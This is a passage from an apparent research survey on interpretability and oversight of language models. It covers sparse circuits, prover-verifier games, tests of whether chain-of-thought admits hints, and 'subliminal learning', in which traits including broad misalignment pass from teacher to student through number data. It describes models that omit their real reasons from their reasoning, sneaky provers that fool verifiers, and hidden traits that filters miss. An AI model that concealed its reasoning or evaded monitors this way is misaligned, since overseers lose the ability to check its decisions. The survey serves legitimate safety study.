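The critique's author stresses that the results show a fault in pruning and have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. The replication may also have made the problem worse by setting deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. The author later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the simple pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes.

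Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, causal scrubbing. It replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activation with its values on other inputs, and the circuit should still work. So a small, readable circuit is a hypothesis about the model that researchers have to test on inputs they didn't use to find it.

### Copies that agree only on familiar inputs

The same failure occurs with simpler ways of reducing a model. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the keys and queries of one attention layer and compared the result with the original model.

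On familiar patterns of brackets, the simplified copy agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time with as few as four dimensions. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy often answered differently. An analyst who studied the copy would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

A second simplification by Friedman and colleagues erred in the other direction. It made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring token instead of spreading its attention. The copy matched the original well on every test except brackets nested more than 10 deep, where the original was about 75% accurate and the copy did slightly better. An analyst who studied only the copy would miss this weakness in the original.

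They also tested larger models that predict the next character of Java code. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it was not lower on more deeply nested Java code. The drop was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head that seemed to copy such names reduced agreement on them to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

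Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification keeps the features that vary most on the data used to make it. In the bracket model, these included whether the depth was odd or even, which often sufficed for familiar sequences. Finer distinctions accounted for little of the variation but mattered on new sequences. A hidden reason that rarely comes into play would also account for little of the variation, so a simplification could lose it. The models were small, though, and the researchers made the copies by simplifying one component at a time rather than by training a student on a teacher.

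Korznikov and colleagues could test directly whether a trained copy recovers a teacher's parts, because they knew the parts in advance. They trained a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates a layer's mapping from inputs to outputs, on the legible layer described earlier. The transcoder had the same number of neurons as the layer and the same number active at a time. Its normalised error was only 0.01, but the average similarity between a true neuron's output direction and the closest one in the transcoder was 0.709, where 1 is a perfect match. A sparse autoencoder, which only rebuilds the layer's outputs, scored 0.465 on the same measure.

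A copy can also reproduce a model's behaviour through different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose true circuits are known. The cross-layer transcoder, a related kind of replacement, matched the toy model's behaviour but replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones.

### Describing weights one at a time

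If pruning is unreliable and needs a task, one can start from individual weights instead. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero and find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes short Python tests for what those places have in common, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

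To score a test $f$, they remove the weight everywhere, restore it only where $f$ is true, and measure how much of the damage this repairs:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}$$

$\text{CE}_0$ is the original model's loss, $\text{CE}_f$ is the loss after restoring the weight only where $f$ is true, and $\Delta\text{CE}$ is the increase in loss from removing the weight everywhere. They also restore the weight only where $f$ is false, which should repair almost none of that increase. A description passes if the first restoration repairs at least 75% of the increase, the second repairs at most 25%, and $f$ is true for no more than half of the text. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the "import or from" test scored 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

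Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's summary gives the share of weights with one short description as 12 to 31%. The exact share depends on how strictly they check the description on new text, as these figures for nonzero weights show:

| Model | Passes on one new sample of text | Passes reliably on ten samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
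| Dense model from the replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense language model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is large under either standard and doesn't depend on pruning. This supports the view that sparse training itself makes a model easier to understand, which the critique had left open. The method could also reveal a reason nobody had suspected, because it examines the weights without targeting a particular task.

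Most nonzero weights still have no reliable description, so a hidden reason could easily go unnoticed in them. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. They are mostly tests of one word or its neighbours, and can't easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". One weight in the quote circuit scored −0.98 when the test used only the current token, but 0.83 when it could also use up to eight previous tokens. A weight that responds to hints of an applicant's ethnicity across a whole letter would probably count as uninterpretable.

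### Cost, and a way to start from the dense weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues also haven't scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They think completely explaining a leading model this way is infeasible, and instead propose bridged models for narrow subjects such as deception, which might support a safety case.

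Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid most of the cost by starting from the dense model's own weights. Their method, SWD, approximates a weight matrix $W$ as the product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form one unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses $A$ and $B$ so that $hAB$ is close to $hW$ for activations $h$ from a sample of text. People can then rank the units by their effect on a task and keep only the highest-ranked ones, as in other circuit methods.

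Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, a dense model from 2019, and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both had 26.8 million nonzero weights in those matrices.

| Model | Text used | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWD | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| SWD, then fine-tuned | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2,884 million tokens | 3.45 |

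Fine-tuning used less than 1% of the text and reached the same loss. The fine-tuned model's circuits worked on all four test tasks. The other model's circuits were comparable on two tasks, but removing them did little or no damage to performance on the remaining two. For single matrices, the approach also worked in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, far more than any of the weight-sparse transformers above.

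SWD without fine-tuning is a promising way to look for a hidden reason because it starts from the weights that contain it. Fine-tuning weakens that link because it trains the nonzero values to predict text rather than to match the dense model, so a quirk that makes predictions worse could fade. Yan and colleagues also score each circuit against the replacement it came from, so the scores don't show whether the dense model uses the same circuit.

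The choice of text also matters because, when the method can't reproduce the matrix exactly, it prioritises the directions that activations in the sample use most. If the bank factorised its network using ordinary applications, a rule for a few unusual ones could be lost in the error. Yan and colleagues' zero-data version uses no text and weights every direction equally. With 75% fewer nonzero values than the original matrix, it reproduced the weights with a lower relative error than the version that used text (0.366 versus 0.415), but it preserved the model's usual behaviour less well. An analyst looking for a rare rule might benefit from trying both.

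## Provers trained to write checkable solutions

Tracing a model's weights is slow even when most of them are zero. With a prover, people check the written solution instead. The network stays opaque, so a hidden reason in it may never appear in the solution.

### The prover-verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a language model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

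Their remedy is a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, a much smaller model that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A prompt puts the prover in one of two roles. In the helpful role, training rewards correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it rewards wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Each round has three steps:

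1. Train the verifier on solutions from the original prover and those of earlier rounds, labelled by whether the final answer is correct.
2. Train the prover in both roles against that verifier.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The reward depends on $V'$, a solution's verifier score minus the average score for a batch of attempts at the same problem:

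$$R = \begin{cases} \pm V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sign is positive if the solution fits the role and negative otherwise. Even in the helpful role, a correct solution that scores below average gets −1, so the prover isn't rewarded for a correct solution that the verifier can't recognise as correct.

The game is meant to produce two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier moves first, has an equilibrium exactly when both properties hold.

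Real networks only approximate this. To estimate soundness, the researchers trained new sneaky provers against each verifier and measured how long the provers took to find convincing wrong solutions. This generally took longer against later verifiers. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust.

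### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. People were slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the model trained only for accuracy than solutions from the original model. Their speed and accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions improved over the rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved substantially more problems than the original model did. This is encouraging because a small model, rather than people, had shaped the helpful prover's writing.

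People also seemed to find the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot in later rounds. The evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

Training a prover to write legible solutions made it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the prover trained in the game and 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suggested that one model could find the answer and a second could turn its working into a readable justification, and Kim and Lee built such a system.

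### A translator for a fixed solver

This work comes closer than any other on provers to distilling an opaque teacher into a legible student. The teacher is a solver trained only for correct answers and then frozen, and the student is a translator that rewrites the solver's solutions. Unlike a distilled tree, the translator reads the teacher's working every time it runs, so it never has to solve the problem alone. Both models start from Llama-2-7b-chat, and shared starting weights matter for the trait transfer described in the next section.

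The translator also has two roles. In the "faithful" role, it must keep the solver's answer. In the "sneaky" role, it receives the correct answer and must argue for a different one. A smaller verifier learns to identify the solutions with correct answers.

For the faithful role, let $v'$ be a translation's verifier score, standardised within a group of four attempts, and let $c_s$ be 1 if the solver's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

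$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the translator changes the answer} \\ -2 & \text{if it keeps the answer and } v' \le 0 \\ (2c_s - 1)\,v' & \text{if it keeps the answer and } v' > 0 \end{cases}$$

Here are the rewards for four translations that all keep the solver's answer:

| Standardised verifier score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
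| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

The reward discourages persuasive arguments for wrong answers: when the solver is wrong, a very convincing translation earns less than a mildly convincing one. But correcting the answer loses the translator 2 points, more than it would lose for any convincing translation. The translator should therefore pass on the solver's mistakes, leaving the verifier to catch them.

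Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator gave the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The 22.3% figure probably exaggerates the advantage over the ordinary game, because it comes from Kim and Lee's own version of that game. They used different models from Kirchner and colleagues and stopped in the fourth round. Their prover also had to write its proof without first working out the problem, which they acknowledge may explain part of its poor result.

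Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they ran no human tests, so nobody knows whether people can check them more easily. One of their samples shows that a shorter solution isn't always easier to check. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver calculates 126 for today and adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator's solution gives the 42 and the 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution contains the same two steps but answers 126, so a reader has to supply the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

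### The same answer by another route

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is fidelity, not faithfulness in Rudin's sense. They instruct the translator to use the "exact same reasoning", but the reward compares only the answers.

Suppose the problem is to simplify 16/64.

| | Working | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solver | Cross out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64 | 1/4 |
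| Translator | Divide the top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 |

The translator's proof is valid, so a good verifier accepts it and it counts as faithful, even though it replaces the solver's reason with another that gives the same output. Someone who reads the proof would conclude that the solver can simplify fractions, but given 12/24, the solver crosses out the 2s and answers 1/4 instead of 1/2.

Training may encourage this kind of replacement. Crossing out digits usually gives wrong answers, so a verifier trained on enough examples of it should give that method a low score. The translator would then get a higher reward for writing a proper derivation instead. It may still usually keep the solver's method, since the solver's working is in its input, but Kim and Lee did not measure how often it does.

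Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as the ability to verify a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it", and treat explaining the prover's reasoning as a separate goal.

### When a valid proof is enough

When a problem has a checkable answer, a defender of the method can reply that nobody needs the solver's reason. The fraction 16/64 equals 1/4 however the solver got there. If the solver wrongly reduces 12/24 to 1/4, the translator has to argue for 1/4, and a sound verifier rejects the argument. On this view, the solver's bad method does harm only when it produces a wrong answer, which the verifier catches.

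*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an especially strict form of this, the "self-proving models" of Amit and colleagues. A fixed, hand-specified verifier questions the model about each answer during use, and the verifier must be sound against every possible prover.

This reply depends on how good the check is. Kirchner and colleagues could test their verifiers only against a few kinds of attack, and human checkers make mistakes too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found models using subtly illogical steps that made speculative answers to hard maths problems look rigorously proved.

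Even a perfect check is not enough when the motive for a decision matters. Suppose the bank's policy allows, but does not require, it to reject anyone whose debts exceed 35% of their income. Of 200 applicants over that limit, 100 live in the penalised postcodes. The network rejects 90 of those 100 and 10 of the other 100. A translator then writes to all 100 rejected applicants that their debts exceed 35% of their income and that the policy allows rejection.

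Every letter is true and agrees with the network's decision, so an auditor who checks the letters one by one finds nothing wrong. But the debts can't explain why the network rejected these people and approved 100 others who were also over the limit. To find the postcode rule, the auditor would have to compare the two groups, which the letters would not help her do.

The games also need correct answers, both to label the verifier's training examples and to define what counts as sneaky. The bank lacks these for many applicants because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If the bank treated the network's decisions as correct, the verifier would learn to accept justifications for any decision the network made, including rejections based on postcode. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where correct answers are hard to obtain. They hope that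 training on varied problems with known answers would generalise to problems without them, but have not tested this.

### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

The solver's own working may also leave out its real reasons, although we have assumed so far that it shows them. To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint is probably the reason, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

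In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward acknowledged this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

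Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, and it also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Share of changed answers where the reasoning acknowledges it |
| --- | --- |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
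| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to check whether the reasoning relied on the hint, which gave 53.9% for the professor's opinion. A second method, which began with a keyword search, gave 97.3%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier 39%, partly because the new hints were more explicit. So the difference between the 2025 and 2026 figures is not good evidence that models have become more likely to disclose their reasons.

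In 2026 another researcher ran a version of the test on thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All of them still followed some wrong hints. The models were less likely to acknowledge a hint in their reasoning when the hinted answer was correct, by a median of 34 percentage points. Stricter checks reduced the difference to about 20 points, and for many of the newest models the researcher could see only summaries of the reasoning. Still, the pattern is a problem for anyone who relies on checking answers, because a correct hint leads to an answer that passes the check, and the model is then more likely to leave the hint out of its reasoning.

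Young also compared the models' reasoning with the final answers they wrote for users. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. The final answer is a little like a translation of the reasoning, and these models usually left the hint out of it. Kim and Lee's translator might also leave hints out. Giving their solver a hint and checking for it in both the solver's text and the translation would test this.

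### Questions with no correct answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested questions closer to the bank's, which have no answer key. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The model also receives information about the user's preferences, either in the user's message or in a file that a tool returns. They checked whether the answer followed the preference and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it.

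In all 15 open-weight models, answers that followed the preference without such a record were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the information came from a tool. Some of these answers may be coincidences. Each question has two sides, and the preferences favor each side equally often, so a model that ignored them would still match many by chance.

In a more informative test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna acted as a monitor, reading the transcripts and scoring how far each answer had been tailored. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer raised the AUC by at most 0.019, with no detectable gain when the preference came from a tool.

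The reasoning may also have no effect on the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures a step's importance by letting the model finish its reasoning many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. If the step matters, the share of runs that reach the original answer differs between the two sets.

They applied this to a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 100 personal conflicts in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong. A cue suggesting that the writer was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37% to 95%. Without the cue, 58% of responses contained at least one step that clearly shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points, compared with 15% with the cue. So in most cued responses, the steps did little to change an answer that was already likely.

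Reading more carefully may not solve this. Du and colleagues trained other models to pick out the important steps in solutions to maths problems from the text alone. These models reached roughly half of the highest score possible given the measurement noise when the solutions were wrong, but only 10 to 20% of it when they were correct.

### What the working can still reveal

The best evidence in favour of reading a model's working is METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI models, gave three models maths problems they could not solve and clues to the answers. Some clues were too complicated to use without written working. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three where the reasoning plausibly neither showed the necessary steps nor mentioned the clue.

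METR also showed another model the problem and the solution, but not the clue, and had it decide whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of clue use and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. It did almost as well on simple clues, which the solver often didn't mention in its reasoning.

This is good news for detecting complicated plans, which a model may be unable to carry out without writing something down. It is less reassuring for the bank, because a model could penalise applicants for their postcode without any written working. An answer to a very hard maths problem also looks suspicious without a derivation, whereas a loan decision can nearly always be justified by citing income or debt.

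Anthropic judged the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, to be "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". That can be true even if the reasoning omits some causes. For example, an auditor could correctly predict a rejection from reasoning about debt without learning that the applicant's postcode also contributed to it.

Keeping the solver and the translator separate does have an advantage. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning to be legible could make the model more likely to hide its intentions. With a separate translator, the legibility training applies only to the translation. An overseer should therefore keep and read the solver's original working too, because it might still contain a reference to a leaked answer key that the translator has replaced with a valid proof.

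## Traits passed on through unrelated data

Reading a teacher model's original working helps only if its reasons leave a trace that a reader can recognise. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a teacher can pass on a trait through text with no recognisable connection to the trait, even text made up entirely of numbers.

### Number sequences from a teacher that loves owls

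The main experiment has four steps:

1. Give a language model a trait, either by fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) or through a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The prompt might tell it to love owls.
2. Have this teacher continue lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
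4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on what remains, then ask it for its favourite animal.

The student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time when the teacher was GPT-4.1, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, gave the same answers 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems.

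Misalignment also carried over. One teacher was broadly misaligned, meaning it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from its output. In the maths version of the experiment, they kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning. The students still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with number sequences and open-weight models. In one setting, 29.55% of the student's valid answers were misaligned.

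Cloud and colleagues then looked for the traits in the training data. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. It had still passed to the student, and anyone who thought to ask the student about animals could have found it.

Skills can pass in the same way as simple traits like a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model became better at counting letters after training on those answers.

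### A digit classifier that never saw a digit

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network for handwritten digits. The network has ten class outputs, one per digit, and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Teacher and student start from the same random weights. The teacher learns to classify digits using only its class outputs. The student then learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. Its training includes no digit images or labels, but it still learns to recognise digits.

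In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with 100 random starts. The students averaged 55.28% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing, and ranged from 26% to 76%.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the class outputs and the extra outputs interact only through the hidden layers they share. Learning digits changes the teacher's hidden layers, which changes its extra outputs. To reproduce those outputs, the student has to adjust its own hidden layers, which moves them partly towards the teacher's. The student's untrained class outputs can use the adjusted layers because they started with the same weights as the teacher's.

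### Why one small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove a general theorem about this, and a version with squared loss takes only a few lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $f(x;\theta)$ the outputs that a model with weights $\theta$ gives on input $x$. Acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights slightly:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon d_T$$

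Here $d_T$ is the direction of the move and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Let $J$ be the Jacobian at $\theta_0$, a table of how fast each output on $x$ changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by approximately

$$f(x;\theta_T) - f(x;\theta_0) \approx \varepsilon J d_T$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and minimises $\tfrac12\lVert f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta_T)\rVert^2$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes its weights by

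$$\delta_S = \eta J^\top\big(f(x;\theta_T) - f(x;\theta_0)\big) \approx \eta\varepsilon J^\top J d_T$$

The inner product of the two moves is therefore

$$d_T \cdot \delta_S \approx \eta\varepsilon\, d_T^\top J^\top J d_T = \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J d_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A positive inner product means the moves are less than 90 degrees apart. The argument holds for any $x$, so it applies to noise images as well as digits. The product is zero only if, to this order of approximation, the teacher's move does not change its outputs for $x$.

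*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same inner product to show that the student gets closer to the teacher. The squared distance between their weights changes by $\lVert\delta_S\rVert^2 - 2\varepsilon\, d_T\cdot\delta_S$, which is negative if the product is positive and the student's step is small enough. If the teacher took a single gradient step that improved some score, the student's step also improves that score, or at least doesn't worsen it.

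For example, suppose a model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, which both start at 0. Its liking for owls is $w_1$, and its score for a certain number is $w_1 + w_2$. The teacher is a copy of this model with $w_1$ raised to 0.1, which raises both scores to 0.1. The student is another copy, with both weights still at 0, and it trains only on the teacher's number score. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step moves both of its weights to 0.05. The student then matches the teacher's number score exactly and has half of the teacher's liking for owls.

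A student from another family could compute the number score in the same way but have a liking for owls of $-w_1$. The same step would teach it the same thing about the number but make it like owls less, because $w_1$ has the opposite effect on that liking.

### After the first step

The result doesn't require squared loss. With soft outputs and cross-entropy, a similar argument gives another quantity that cannot be negative. With text sampled from the teacher, the result holds on average if the samples are unfiltered. Filtering changes what the student imitates, so the exact guarantee doesn't cover the experiments above, though the effect still appeared in them.

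Real training also takes many steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local statement, which applies near the shared starting point. The linear approximation gets worse if the teacher has moved far from that point. Many different weight changes can also produce the same outputs, so a student can match its teacher through changes unrelated to the trait.

Kitkana and Arora compared the update that imitates the extra outputs with the update that would improve digit recognition at each step of a full training run of the digit classifier. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075, equivalent to an angle of about 89.6 degrees. The two updates were therefore almost perpendicular, with a slight bias toward better digit recognition.

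That slight bias produced the whole effect. Removing the shared component from each update reduced average accuracy to 10.14%, but the students matched the extra outputs about as well as before. Two students can therefore match the teacher almost equally well on the distillation inputs even though only one has acquired the trait.

### What carries the trait in a language model

The derivation doesn't identify which numbers matter or what the student learns from them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe two earlier proposals. One is token entanglement, in which raising the probability of one token (a unit of text that a model reads and writes) can also raise the probability of an unrelated token. A teacher that favours "owl" might therefore write certain numbers more often, and training on those numbers might make the student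 favour "owl". But transfer still occurred when other researchers excluded entangled tokens from training.

Those researchers instead pointed to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different favourite animals would continue a list differently. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that ignoring these positions during training eliminates the effect.

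Blank and colleagues compared how the trait prompt shifts the teacher's activations with how fine-tuning shifts the student's. For each model, they computed the average shift as a steering vector, a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The two vectors pointed in similar directions.

They also removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, and students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the shift along the student's vector removed over half of the student's trait behaviour. Adding that vector to the untrained model produced the trait without any fine-tuning.

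This helps explain why some preferences don't transfer. For four of 16 animals, neither adding the teacher's vector directly to the model nor training it on numbers ever made it name the animal. Students even learned random steering vectors, but they gained no recognisable trait because those vectors had no recognisable meaning.

Liu and colleagues describe how the signal builds up. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, they define the preference gap as

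$$G(p,r) = \log P(r \mid \text{trait prompt}, p) - \text{average of } \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt}, p)$$

where the average is over several neutral prompts. If a list of numbers has probability 0.012 under the owl prompt and 0.010 under each neutral one, its gap is $\log 1.2$, or 0.18. A teacher with the owl prompt writes such lists more often, so its average gap is at least zero.

A response's gap barely predicted the effect of a single training step on that response, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. But small effects added up over many steps, as in the digit classifier. When Liu and colleagues sorted responses into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift towards the trait after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85.

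These explanations mostly fit together, since divergence tokens concern where the signal lies in the data, steering vectors concern what the student learns, and drift concerns how it accumulates. But the form of the signal seems to vary between models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's sequences with independent random draws that matched only how often the teacher wrote each number first. These synthetic lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, compared with 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

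### Does the effect need low-rank training?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. The rank $r$ limits the change to $r$ independent directions, a limit that full fine-tuning doesn't have.

Nief and colleagues found that traits transferred most strongly at intermediate LoRA ranks and not at all under full fine-tuning, so they called the effect an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models. They concluded that transfer in language models requires low-rank training and an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step size separately for each weight.

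The digit classifier result contradicts any general version of this claim, because the students acquired the trait when all their weights were trained. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that difference. A result from a small classifier isn't enough to settle the question for language models, but later experiments on them settle it.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the peak arose because Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher rate. When they tuned the rate for each rank, rank 1 transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning also worked with much more data, and a student trained this way on a million sequences from an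 owl-loving teacher named owls 86% of the time. Tang and colleagues also got transfer under full fine-tuning with a non-adaptive optimiser.

Low rank therefore strengthens the transfer of simple preferences but isn't necessary for it. Feng and colleagues suggest that giving a model a favourite animal takes only a simple change, and that a low-rank update is more likely to learn this change than to memorise individual sequences. Recognising ten digits is more complex, and the digit classifier's accuracy rose with rank up to about 16.

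Nief and colleagues' finding that transfer depends on context still matters for inspection. They trained a student under its default system prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt, but in 12.9% under an empty prompt, not far above the 8.9% baseline. An auditor who used the empty prompt could easily miss the preference. The choice of questions also matters. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", the model's own name, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in answers to everyday questions.

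### How much must teacher and student share?

In the derivation, shared initialisation means that the teacher and student have the same weights when the teacher starts to acquire the trait. For a fine-tuned language model, those are the weights after pretraining, the long initial training on general text. Two models that start pretraining with the same random weights but are trained on different text don't meet this condition.

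Cloud and colleagues' results fitted this well. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did transmit traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, says that the base models must be the same or "behaviourally matched" for traits to pass between them.

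*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an intuitive explanation in which the link between a preference and the resulting numbers is arbitrary, like the output of a random network. Only a student with the same link would be able to work back from the numbers to the preference.

Tang and colleagues tested the condition by varying one thing at a time. For each pair of models they trained many students with different settings. They counted how many gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and how much those students had gained over their matched controls:

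| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same pretrained Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different random weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

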